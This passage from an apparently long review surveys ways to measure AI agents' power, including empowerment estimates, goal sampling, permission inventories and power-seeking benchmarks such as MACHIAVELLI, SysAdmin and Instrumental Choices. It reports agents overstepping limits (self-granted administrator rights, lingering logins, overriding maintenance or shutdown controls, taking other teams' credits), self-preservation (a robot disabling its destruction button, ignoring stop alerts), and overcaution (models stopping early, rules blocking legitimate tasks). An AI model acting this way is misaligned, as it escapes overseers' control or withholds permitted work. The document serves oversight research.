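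This is the closest test so far of a proxy that detects access that a measure of holdings would miss. Logging in did not change the agent's money or compute, and a count of accounts would have registered the login only if someone had thought to include that account. EELMA gave valid passwords higher scores, although nobody had specified what a password was, because different pages tended to follow them.

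The experiment falls short of testing for latent power. EELMA scored the password when the agent used it. If the agent had read the password and kept it for later, it could have logged in at any time, but EELMA would have had no login to score.

The agent also had to log in to do its assigned task, and its instructions told it where to find the credentials. Song and colleagues accept that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and they propose EELMA as a preliminary screen. To work as a screen, it would have to pick out important actions from all the others in a transcript. Comparing entries the researchers had already labeled valid or invalid is easier, and an operator could get the same information from the website's login records. EELMA would be more useful for forms of access that nobody had thought to record.

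### Influence that does not help

EELMA can give high scores to agents that are merely erratic. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the τ-bench benchmark, where agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, the estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, in the same order as the rewards. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3 to 7 percent of the time, the order reversed.

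The smaller models had invented many kinds of invalid tool call, which produced different error messages. Knowing which call an agent had made therefore helped to predict what it would see next, and this counts as influence under the definition. The agent could affect the error messages without getting closer to a goal, as with the switches in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example.

Off-site browsing raised another score. In 43 of 106 Reddit runs, Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated site, most often for the real reddit.com. It did poorly on the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was comparable to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues treat this score as inflated, which is right if the purpose is to measure how well an agent does its job. But an agent that has left its test environment for the open internet may have gained access that matters to an overseer. The overseer can't tell from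 the score alone whether the agent gained such access or only received a stream of error messages, so somebody would have to read the transcripts.

Song and colleagues also acknowledge that EELMA does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. Suppose an agent's summary persuades a committee to reject an application. If the committee meets after the transcript ends, the data won't include its decision. Even if a later message reports the decision, EELMA would have to learn which small changes in the summary led to which decisions. If an agent is one of a firm's two payment approvers and the other leaves, the agent's transcripts may look the same as before.

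### Newer models and methods

The models in these experiments were old by late 2026, and many of their runs ended in failure. More capable agents should make fewer invalid calls, which would remove one source of misleading scores. But they may choose the same successful action more consistently, which would lower their effective empowerment unless the evaluator gave them more varied tasks. A search found no study that applied EELMA to newer models, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

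*Epistemic Empowerment and Belief Curvature in LLM Agents* (MacDonald, 2026) proposes a measure of empowerment over a language model's own beliefs. It concerns matters such as whether the model fixates on one hypothesis or takes actions that challenge its beliefs, rather than its influence over what people believe.

*Scaling Empowered Agents* returns to capacity. Its agents learn a range of skills, and the method estimates how much information the choice of skill could carry about states many steps later. This comes closer to measuring unused options, because the agent practices behaviors that no task requires. To do the same with a language-model agent, an evaluator would have to let it try its permissions and tools in a realistic copy of the systems it can reach, since it might spend money or delete files in the real ones.

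## Counting attainable goals and usable permissions

An evaluator can measure what an agent could do by assigning it many goals in a realistic copy of the systems it can reach and counting how many it achieves. If no such copy is available, the evaluator can still list the agent's permissions, including those it has never used. Both methods can detect options that EELMA misses because those options never appear in the agent's transcripts.

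### Sampling goals

To sample goals, an evaluator saves the environment and the agent, including its context and notes, at a checkpoint. The evaluator then starts a separate run from that checkpoint for each goal and records whether the agent succeeds. Repeating this at a later checkpoint shows whether the agent can do more than before. If each goal is worth 1 if achieved and 0 otherwise, the success rate is the agent's average reward, so it is a rough estimate of the version of POWER that covers only the policies an agent knows.

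Suppose a firm's agent achieves 40 of 100 goals at one checkpoint and 62 of 100 a week later. During the week it found an administrator's password in an old log file, but its money, accounts and permissions stayed the same. The success rate rose by 0.22, with a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.62 × 0.38/100), or about 0.07. The rise is about three standard errors and so is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.08 to 0.36.

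This calculation assumes a fresh sample of goals at each checkpoint. Using the same 100 goals at both checkpoints usually gives a more precise estimate, because easy and hard goals then affect both rates equally. If the agent gained 26 goals and lost 4, the standard error falls to about 0.05. The evaluator can also check which 26 goals the agent gained. If nearly all of them involve systems that the password opens, the password probably explains the rise.

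The result depends heavily on who picks the goals. If all 100 were refund requests, the password would probably make no difference, but if a security team chose them with passwords in mind, the rise could be much larger than 0.22. An evaluator can limit this problem by fixing the goals before the first checkpoint and reporting separate rates for different kinds of goal, such as spending money, reading data and changing software. Goals the overseer particularly fears need their own list, because gaining the ability to delete the firm's backups might raise the overall rate by only 0.01.

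The goals also need to vary in length. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes an agent by its highest failure rate over all goals up to a given depth, where depth is the number of subgoals a goal combines. This is stricter than an average, since an agent that always fails one kind of goal gets the worst possible score. An average is more useful for an overseer, but it should also include deeper goals, because a sample of one-step goals would miss an agent's ability to carry out a long plan.

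Some goals come true whatever the agent does. For example, a website will usually still be running tomorrow even if the agent does nothing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues correct for this by comparing how often the agent achieves the goal it pursues with a chance rate, which is the average share of all the listed goals that a run satisfies, intended or not. From these two rates they derive the minimum information the outcomes carry about the goal. If an agent achieves 62 percent of the goals it pursues and a typical run satisfies 5 percent of the list, the minimum is about 1.75 bits. If a typical run satisfies half the list, the minimum is only 0.04 bits at the same success rate.

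### Weak elicitation and cost

Elicitation means getting an agent to perform as well as it can. If the evaluator does this badly, the agent will fail at goals it could achieve with a better prompt or more attempts, and the success rate will understate its power. An agent might also refuse a goal, or fail on purpose if it recognizes the test. The success rate is therefore closer to a lower bound on ability than to an estimate of it.

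Small changes in wording can greatly change how many tasks a model completes. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated tasks that any of six tools could complete. In one condition, they added a note to each tool's description giving a typical response time, which was irrelevant to the task, and a sentence explaining the note. DeepSeek-v3.2 then completed 87.1 percent of tasks, up from 66.7 percent, and ended far fewer tasks without calling any tool. This increase of 0.204 is nearly as large as the rise of 0.22 in the example, although the model's access had not changed.

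An agent's context always differs between checkpoints, so a similar rise could appear without any real gain in power. To check for this, an evaluator can run each agent in the other's environment. If the later agent does better in both environments, the cause is in its context or notes, though the evaluator would still have to find out whether it was a password or just more encouraging instructions.

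Short tests are cheap. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran 13,600 scenarios on commercially hosted models for about 118 dollars, less than a cent each, but each run had at most five turns and used simulated tools. Testing goals that take an agent a day in a full copy of a firm's systems would cost far more. Detecting small changes in power also requires large samples. An evaluator would need about 780 goals at each checkpoint for a rise of 0.05 to equal two standard errors.

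Alternatively, evaluators can study a few tasks closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes evaluations that use one or a few tasks, rely on detailed reading of logs, and let people help when the agent hits an obstacle incidental to the ability being tested. This help should improve elicitation, since a login page that fails to load would no longer count against the agent. But with only ten goals at each checkpoint, the standard error in the example would be about 0.22, as large as the rise. It may be best to run many short goals automatically and read the logs from a sample of the failures.

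### Measuring the power people keep

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham count attainable goals for people instead of agents. They introduced their metric in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. In the revised version, a goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The person's capability for goal *g* in state *s* is 1 if *s* already satisfies *g*, and 0 if the process has ended without reaching it. Otherwise it is:

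*C*(*s*, *g*) = *γ* × the average of *C*(*s*′, *g*) over the possible next states *s*′

A person's capability for a goal is the probability that they will reach it, discounted for delay. At *γ* = 0.9, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. The probabilities account for people's mistakes, so an option that people would rarely manage to use adds little.

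Individual power combines the capabilities for all of a person's possible goals:

*I*(*s*) = log₂ of the sum over *g* of *C*(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*

The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose among *k* goals and reach any of them for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, can reach any of four goals with probability 1/2. With *ζ* = 2, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so this person has 0 bits, the same as someone with a single certain outcome.

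To combine the power of several people, the metric uses:

*P*(*s*) = −log₂ of the sum over people of 2^(−*ξI*(*s*))

A larger *ξ* gives more protection to whoever has the least power. With two people and *ξ* = 1, the results are:

| Individual power (bits) | Combined power *P* |
|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 and 10 | −0.001 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.58 |

If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. The long-term version of the metric combines *P* over future times and possible futures, with extra weight on those in which people have little power.

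### What an agent does when it maximizes human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot to increase a person's power in a small gridworld, where a locked door separated the person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

The other reported behavior comes from mathematical analysis of simple cases. For example, the robot may ask a person to confirm an order in case it was a mistake. If the person makes an error 10 percent of the time and *γ* is 0.99, obeying at once gives a capability of 0.891. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.964, but asking for two gives 0.958 because of the extra delay and chances for error. The robot will also avoid offering more options than a person can handle, and will make binding commitments so that people can predict what it will do.

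The robot will usually let people pause it, but in most versions of the model it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It may also gain more power for itself than for the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. A rise in measured human power is therefore no evidence that the robot's own power is under control, and an overseer would have to measure the two separately.

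### What a fall in human power reveals

As a measurement, the metric can detect effects on people that do not change what the agent itself can do. The robot that blocks a doorway is one example. Claire Yang, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues provide experimental evidence in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, though they measure effective empowerment instead of goal attainment. They trained assistants to help a user on small grids containing boxes, walls and a bystander.

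In one condition, the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. In 27 of 100 layouts, an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did. With an assistant trained to infer the user's goal and help with it, this happened in 96 layouts. Both trained assistants had the same actions available, so a measure that depends only on the assistant's options would not distinguish them.

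The harm can also be absent from logs of the assistant's actions. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned not to move the box. Training an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference to it in the rest. The user earned less reward with this change. The bystanders in these experiments did not adapt to the assistant, as real people might.

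Counting attained goals also has an advantage over measuring information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine an interface with two goals that delivers the one a person pursues 90 percent of the time and otherwise delivers neither. If somebody swaps the connections and the person carries on as before, they never get what they want. The capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, but the mutual information stays at 0.9 bits because the pursued goal can still be inferred from the outcome.

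A metric of human power can still miss dependence on an agent. Suppose a manager can reach any of eight goals with certainty and without delay while a helpful agent is working, but only two without it. The manager's power is 3 bits with the agent and 1 bit without it. An overseer who measured power only while the agent was working would miss this dependence. The manager would lose 2 bits if the agent stopped cooperating, so it is worth calculating both figures. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, a large enough difference between the two leads the robot to disable even its pause button.

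These calculations need a model of how people behave, which few firms have. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for large environments to future work and call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach. A firm could start more simply by asking staff to complete a sample of ordinary tasks on a day when the agent is switched off.

### Permission inventories and holding costs

A permission inventory lists everything an agent has authority to do, including things it never does, so it can be much longer than a record of use. In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities on cloud platforms used only 1 percent of their permissions. The principle of least privilege is that a person or program should have only the permissions its task requires.

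The main example is a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks it to summarize the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools. If the user has logged in with an older, broad access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in all the repositories open to that user. The task does not need about 38 of these tools. A transcript would show the assistant using two tools to read some issues, however broad the token was.

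Counting tools understates the excess because it ignores how many repositories each tool can reach. Parkinson and colleagues instead count authority units. An authority unit is one class of operation on one resource, such as writing to the contents of one repository. They suggest a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration (changing settings or deciding who may do what). If the user has 50 repositories, permission to read and write the contents of all of them comes to 50 × (1 + 3) = 200 weighted units, compared with 1 for permission to read a single repository.

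The weights are a matter of judgment, and different choices can reverse a ranking. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) sorts 15 workplace permissions into three tiers with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and puts permission to read a database in the highest-risk tier. Parkinson and colleagues give any kind of reading the lowest weight and deal with the data's sensitivity separately.

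In their proposal, an agent pays by the minute for authority above a small baseline. This is a stock-based penalty in which the holdings are permissions. The system shows the agent the cost of any unused permission it holds, and the agent can stop paying by giving that permission up. In an illustrative simulation, an agent fixing a program first reads the code, asks for permission to write six minutes later, and releases both the read and write permissions six minutes after that. This costs 93 units, whereas requesting both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have cost 240.

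This system gives an agent an incentive to hold few permissions and request more when it needs them. The designers intend this, but it means that the agent's current permissions show only part of its power. The rest is what it could obtain on request, up to a limit the owner sets. An inventory should list this as a latent resource, much like an undrawn credit line.

The budget limits how much of this authority the agent can use. In the simulation, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 per minute, so the agent can use at most 900 in an hour unless the owner approves more. Each weighted unit of extra authority uses at least 1 budget unit per minute, so the agent's extra authority cannot average more than 15 weighted units over the hour. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the budget limits exposure but not harm, since an agent can publish a secret in seconds.

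### Why combinations matter more than sums

An agent that can read private code but cannot send it out cannot leak it, and neither can an agent that can publish text but has no private code. An agent with both permissions can leak the code, so the risk of granting both is greater than the sum of the risks of granting each alone.

The penalty also depends on how close a session is to breaking Parkinson and colleagues' rule against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and an external channel. It is multiplied by 1.5 if the session has one of the three and by 3 if it has two. In the simulation, the agent starts with untrusted input because it reads public issues, so the penalty for reading the code of a public repository is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Writing to the repository as well adds an external channel, which raises the penalty to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. If the multiplier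 had stayed at 1.5, the penalty would have been 6.

Blocking dangerous combinations can also block useful work. Noyan tested three layers of control on tasks from an invented company, and weighted each permission by risk. Limiting agents to what their department might need removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total. Adding a small language model that predicted which permissions each task required raised this to 84.4 percent. The model was trained on 500 tasks and tested on 100 others, and it withheld at least one necessary permission in about a fifth of the test tasks. The third layer, rules against particular combinations, added no measurable benefit.

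When Noyan removed the predictions, the combination rules cut the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but also blocked 6 to 31 percent of their legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that combination rules need a finer classification of permissions and should apply while the agent works. Combinations of permissions matter more than sums, but a crude list of forbidden pairs may not be a practical way to control them.

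### How agents choose among tools

An unused permission would be less of a concern if agents reliably left it alone. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offers three ordinary tools and three with more authority, and any of the six can complete the task. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The ordinary tools return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, when the agent first calls them.

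The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of 11 models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, but below 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

Errors caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after two in 35. General safety training did not reliably help. In one model, training against harmful requests cut the score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training specifically to choose less powerful tools worked better, and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0 percent.

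Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues used the same scenarios to test whether agents choose differently when they know how much authority each tool has. They labeled each tool as read, write or administer and gave it a cost from 1 to 10, though the agent did not have to pay it. They also tried an instruction to use the least privilege necessary and to retry tools at the same level first. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which showed the largest effect from the labels alone, were:

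| What the researchers added | Used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Irrelevant response times | 42.5% | 78.7% | 19.5% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved over-privileged choices by the benchmark's definition, a fall of 19.3 percentage points. But in most cases the agent tried each of the three ordinary tools once and then used a powerful one, which the definition does not count as over-privileged. Every ordinary tool would have worked on a second call, so the agent did not need the extra authority. The instruction had more effect than the labels on whether the agent used a powerful tool at all, and using both worked best for this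 model.

The second column of figures is probably the most relevant to an overseer. Even with both the labels and the instruction, the model used unnecessary authority in 39.3 percent of scenarios. More recent models may do better, but a low rate can also result from giving up early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped, and it completed only 19.9 percent of tasks with nothing added. Its restraint did not lower its power, because it had the same tools as the other models and could have used them under a different prompt or an attacker's instructions. Removing the powerful tools would have lowered its power.

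### What permission lists miss

Parkinson and colleagues distinguish the authority a system has issued from the agent's effective authority, which is everything the agent can actually cause. Effective authority can be larger if, for example, a tool keeps an old access token that nobody recorded. But even a complete record of permissions would leave out other sources of power.

A list of an agent's permissions can understate its power because it leaves out what the agent knows. A password the agent has read remains useful after the agent loses permission to read the file, and an agent may know how to get more out of a permission than its owner expected. The list can also overstate power by including access to a program that the agent does not know how to operate.

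Persuasion is another form of power that penalties on held resources miss. An agent whose only permission is to send messages to a manager may be able to get almost anything the manager can approve. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for one form of this influence in chat transcripts. It counts a conversation as disempowering to the extent that the conversation distorts the user's view of reality or draws them away from their own values. For example, a user deciding what to do with a piece of land might come away believing that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. Privacy restrictions limited the study to single conversations, so it could not follow influence that builds up over months.

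An agent's power also depends on its position among other agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses agents that can approve other people's access and agents that can act through other agents. Parisel proposes drawing a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads or the two can communicate, provided the potential influence is above a threshold set by the organization. An agent's effective autonomy includes the permissions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. If a support agent can write tickets that a deployment agent reads, the deployment agent's power to change the firm's website may count toward the support agent's total. This total is a cautious upper bound, because the deployment agent might ignore the tickets.

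Goal sampling can register knowledge, persuasion and position, but only if the copied environment includes what they act on. A copied server will accept a real password, but the manager and the other agents are harder to copy. If a simulated manager approved every request, a persuasive agent and an unpersuasive one would look equally powerful.

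## What power scores and behavior tests record

Copying a firm's systems and assigning an agent hundreds of goals takes a lot of work, so most published tests of power-seeking are simpler. Researchers put a model in a scenario, decide in advance which actions count as power-seeking, and record how often the model takes them. The result depends on what the model chose to do as well as what it could do.

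### The MACHIAVELLI power score

Pan and colleagues introduced an early test of this kind, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games in which an agent reads a scene and picks one of several actions. Annotators labeled these actions for the points they earn, the harm they do and the power they bring.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) restates the power score as having four parts: physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being, and effects on the social status of the agent or others. An evaluator adds up the annotated effects of each kind over every scene in a playthrough, adds the four totals, and averages the result over several playthroughs.

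The power score covers more than holdings. If the agent's character becomes a general, the score can rise even though no money has changed hands. Waiting does little to lower the score, because each effect counts once and a gain in the last scene counts as much as the same gain in the first. To lower its score by waiting, the agent would have to put off its gains until after the game ended.

The benchmark's power score counts power only when an annotator can see an effect in the scene. If a ruler puts off choosing between two alliances, he keeps both options open, but the annotator may find nothing to label. The same may be true when a courtier becomes indispensable because a rival leaves town. The benchmark labels spying as an ethical violation, so what an agent learns from someone's letters adds nothing to its power score until it uses the information to gain something else.

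### Steering agents away from power

Mujtaba and colleagues tried to lower this score without retraining the agents. They first used reinforcement learning to train an agent for each of ten games to earn as many points as possible. They also trained classifiers, small models that predict whether an action has a given attribute, such as a gain of money. Whenever the agent had to act, they combined the two:

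probability of an action = (1 − *α*) × the agent's probability + *α* × the classifier's probability

In test-time policy shaping, the agent plays as trained at *α* = 0, and the classifier alone determines the action at *α* = 1. In the table, a power score of 100 is the average for an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points (percent of those available) | Money | Social influence | All power |
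|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 150.9 | 167.3 | 163.7 |
| Steered, *α* = 0.5 | 15.6 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 96.4 |
| Steered, *α* = 1 | 11.9 | 91.5 | 58.2 | 87.9 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm and power | 27.7 | 112.7 | 102.0 | 106.3 |

Each steered agent avoided one attribute at a time, so the overall figures for steering are averages. At *α* = 0.5, steering cut the power score by 41 percent and the points by about half. At *α* = 1, it cut the power score by 46 percent, and the agents earned no more points than they would have by acting at random. Some of the fall in power may therefore come from playing badly, since a character who achieves little has fewer chances to gain money or rank.

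A lower score also doesn't show that the agent can do less. Steering changes neither the trained agent nor the actions the game offers. The low scores came from an agent combined with a filter, and whoever controls the filter can remove it. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, using the classifiers to steer penalty-trained agents toward harmful actions. Deception and killing rose close to the levels of agents trained only for points.

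The agent in the last row is more puzzling, because it kept 93 percent of the points while its power score fell by 35 percent. It may have found ways to win that required little power, or it may have relied on advantages that the annotators had not labeled, which would be an example of the substitution effect. Its spying score also fell, from 130 to 111, which counts against the second explanation, but this was the smallest drop of any violation. In the steering experiments, the power attributes correlated negatively with spying and deception, so steering an agent away from power may push it toward gathering information. The researchers attribute the negative correlation to the games, which often offer a milder violation as the alternative to a violent one.

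### SysAdmin and the minimum a task needs

SysAdmin instead tests whether an agent does more than its task requires. Azarm and Wei gave each of seven models ten system administration tasks in a row on the same simulated machine. They repeated this ten times in each of four conditions, for 2,800 tasks in all. In some conditions, the model read that its operators would terminate it if it passed too few tests, or that reviewers would look for shortcuts.

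Another language model acted as judge. It read the full record of commands and the reasons the agent gave for them, looking for actions the task did not strictly require. It decided whether each of these actions fit one of five categories: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification (such as expanding the task without permission) or strategic concealment.

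This standard can count an option as soon as the agent creates it. In one of the benchmark's examples, a user asks for a new account that can only read log files, and the agent also gives itself standing administrator rights. In another, the agent leaves itself a way to log in after the job is finished. Both actions give the agent future access that it may never use, while its money and compute stay the same.

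The judge could also record some information-gathering, because the resource category includes unnecessary data collection. But an agent that comes across a password in a file it had to read for its task has done nothing unnecessary, and neither has an agent that becomes the only administrator because a colleague leaves.

Deciding what a task requires takes judgment. The first versions of the judge flagged too many actions, so the researchers revised its instructions. The final version did not flag unneeded administrator rights if using them was standard practice. This exception is reasonable in a test of misbehavior, but it leaves out a common source of latent power. Azarm and Wei suggest that future work could include such cases as an upper bound.

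Environment modification was more common than resource acquisition, with an average score across the models of 2.38 percent compared with 0.87 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for nearly half of the environment modification, often because it started on later tasks in its queue before anyone had assigned them. The researchers think this was hallucination rather than strategy, so Gemini may not have been the model most inclined to seek power, even though it had the highest power-seeking rate.

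### Checking the judge

The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, a raw rate of 1.82 percent. Two human annotators reviewed these and agreed with the judge in 40 cases. To correct the rates, the researchers needed the judge's specificity, which is the share of harmless tasks it correctly left unflagged, and its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it caught. The formula is:

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

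The specificity was 2,749/2,760, or about 0.996, and the researchers set the sensitivity at 1. The formula gives a rate of 1.43 percent for all the tasks together, or 40 out of 2,800. The rates for individual models range from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other five all below 1.6 percent.

The sensitivity is the weakest figure in this calculation. The annotators checked a random sample of 51 unflagged tasks and then some more, found no power-seeking in any of them, and assumed that the rest of the 2,749 were harmless too. At 95 percent confidence, the 51 random checks alone are compatible with a miss rate of up to 5.7 percent, or about 157 missed cases, nearly four times the number confirmed. The additional checks lower this limit but cannot reduce it to zero. The judge's perfect record on models told to seek power is weak evidence that it missed few cases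 here, because those models' behavior is probably easier to spot than a single unneeded permission.

### Seven shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*

*Instrumental Choices* avoids most of these judgments by checking the final state of the environment. Each of its seven tasks has an official route and one shortcut, which company policy forbids in most versions. A program records whether the agent took the shortcut. Ten models each attempted eight versions of every task three times, for 1,680 samples. The program found 84 shortcuts and the researchers added two after reading transcripts, bringing the total to 86 (5.1 percent of samples).

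The tasks test for several kinds of power:

| Task | Shortcut | What it provides | Whether a count of holdings would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an audit of a token ledger | Moves tokens into a restricted reserve | A changed balance | Yes |
| Cover a shortfall in a cloud budget | Takes credits from another team | Spending power | Yes |
| Submit a computing job by a deadline | Uses a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it | Borrowed access | Only if it includes accounts the agent can merely use |
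| Continue a software rollout | Overrides a maintenance stop | The ability to act despite a stop | No |
| Preserve a training run | Disables cost or shutdown controls | An option kept open | Only as compute that keeps running |
| Finish an analysis before a machine shuts down | Interferes with the shutdown | An option kept open | Only as a machine kept past its deadline |
| Resolve support tickets | Saves hidden notes for future sessions | Information for later use | No |

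Only the first two shortcuts clearly involve holdings. The last combines information with delay, since the notes are useful only in a later session. None of the tasks tests for an advantage of position. The environment has no live users or other agents, so nobody could come to depend on the agent.

The cloud budget, software rollout and machine shutdown tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. The other four tasks, including the one with hidden notes, produced only 13 cases in 960 samples. This is some evidence that the models seldom hide information for later. They could still have carried a lot of information forward through the approved handoff queue, because notes left there for the next session don't count as shortcuts.

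Scoring by final state has its own errors. The researchers reviewed all 86 cases with the help of three language models and found evidence of a real shortcut in 83. In two of the other three, the agent had declined to interfere with the machine's shutdown, but the program apparently counted a command that read a file as one that changed it.

### When the permitted route is blocked

Agents attempted the same tasks in two versions, and the forbidden shortcut worked in both. In the ordinary version, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 samples (1.9 percent). When the researchers blocked the official route, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish, agents took it in 37 of 210 (17.6 percent). A test that included only the ordinary version would not have shown this increase.

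Other changes had smaller effects. Making the policy vague raised the rate by 4.8 points, and permitting the shortcut raised it by 6.2. When agents had permission but the shortcut did not help with the task, the rate was 7.6 points lower than when it did. Telling them the task was critical made no difference. These results suggest that the agents mostly used the shortcuts to finish their work. In 74 of the 83 confirmed cases, they had tried the official route first.

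The rate also fell when the researchers changed only the instructions. In a small follow-up, they gave two Gemini models the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples, but in only 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy. A tool for reporting that the official route was blocked also reduced the rate to 4 of 18, and 14 samples ended with an accepted report. An operator could easily make either change, though the shortcut would still be available.

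### Whether training raises such behavior

If power is useful for most goals, training a model to reach goals might make it more inclined to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as math and coding.

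The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer showed a certain type of reasoning, such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself or merely appearing to share its developers' aims.

| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
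| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning but fell well below its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5 percent after training on example answers to 22.4 percent at the end of training, though the researchers did not test the stages in between. This is evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always makes such reasoning more common.

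The size of the early rise is less certain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75 percent of answers on average. They agreed on only 55 percent at step 200, where the rate peaked, but on 88 percent of the final model's answers, so the fall is better supported than the peak.

Alparslan and colleagues measured what the model wrote in reply to a prompt, and the model had no tools to carry out a plan. A reply about keeping a backup copy could count even though no copy existed, while a model that had quietly gained access to a server would score zero if its reply didn't mention it. Training in math and coding may also make such replies rarer while increasing what a model could do as an agent. The researchers add that reinforcement learning may make this reasoning less likely to appear without removing whatever produces it. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so if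 later copies reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have stopped before reaching a plan.

### Short episodes and fixed categories

These tests are too short to register most delayed accumulation. SysAdmin allows up to 25 turns per task and ten tasks per run. *Instrumental Choices* stops an agent after 160 messages or 30 minutes of working time. An agent that would start gathering resources in its second week would look the same in these tests as one that never would. Azarm and Wei suggest future tests that last days or weeks, so that an agent's control over its environment could build up.

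Task length may matter. In SysAdmin, the judge flagged 8.7 percent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. The researchers used the number of turns to measure difficulty, so harder tasks may have caused the rise, and Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of it.

A rate per task also doesn't show how access can accumulate. Suppose an agent leaves itself a lasting way to log in on one task in 200. If it completes 100 tasks a day and nobody cleans up, after 30 days it will have 15 ways back into the firm's systems, while the rate will still be 0.5 percent.

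Power-seeking rates also depend on how behaviors are categorized. During some SysAdmin tasks, Azarm and Wei sent the agent a security alert with a valid code, telling it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of the alerts. Both models questioned whether the alerts were genuine, because the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages. The refusals may have been caution about fraud, but operators have less control over an agent that ignores a valid order to stop, whatever its reason. Azarm and Wei recorded the refusals on a separate scale, as resistance to goal modification, so the refusals did not affect the power-seeking rates.

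*Instrumental Choices* has a narrower version of the same problem because it mostly checks for one designated shortcut in each task. An agent that copied a password during the cloud budget task but moved no credits would probably count as well behaved. Tests of over-privileged tool choice also depend on a list of tools that someone has sorted in advance.

### Models that suspect a test

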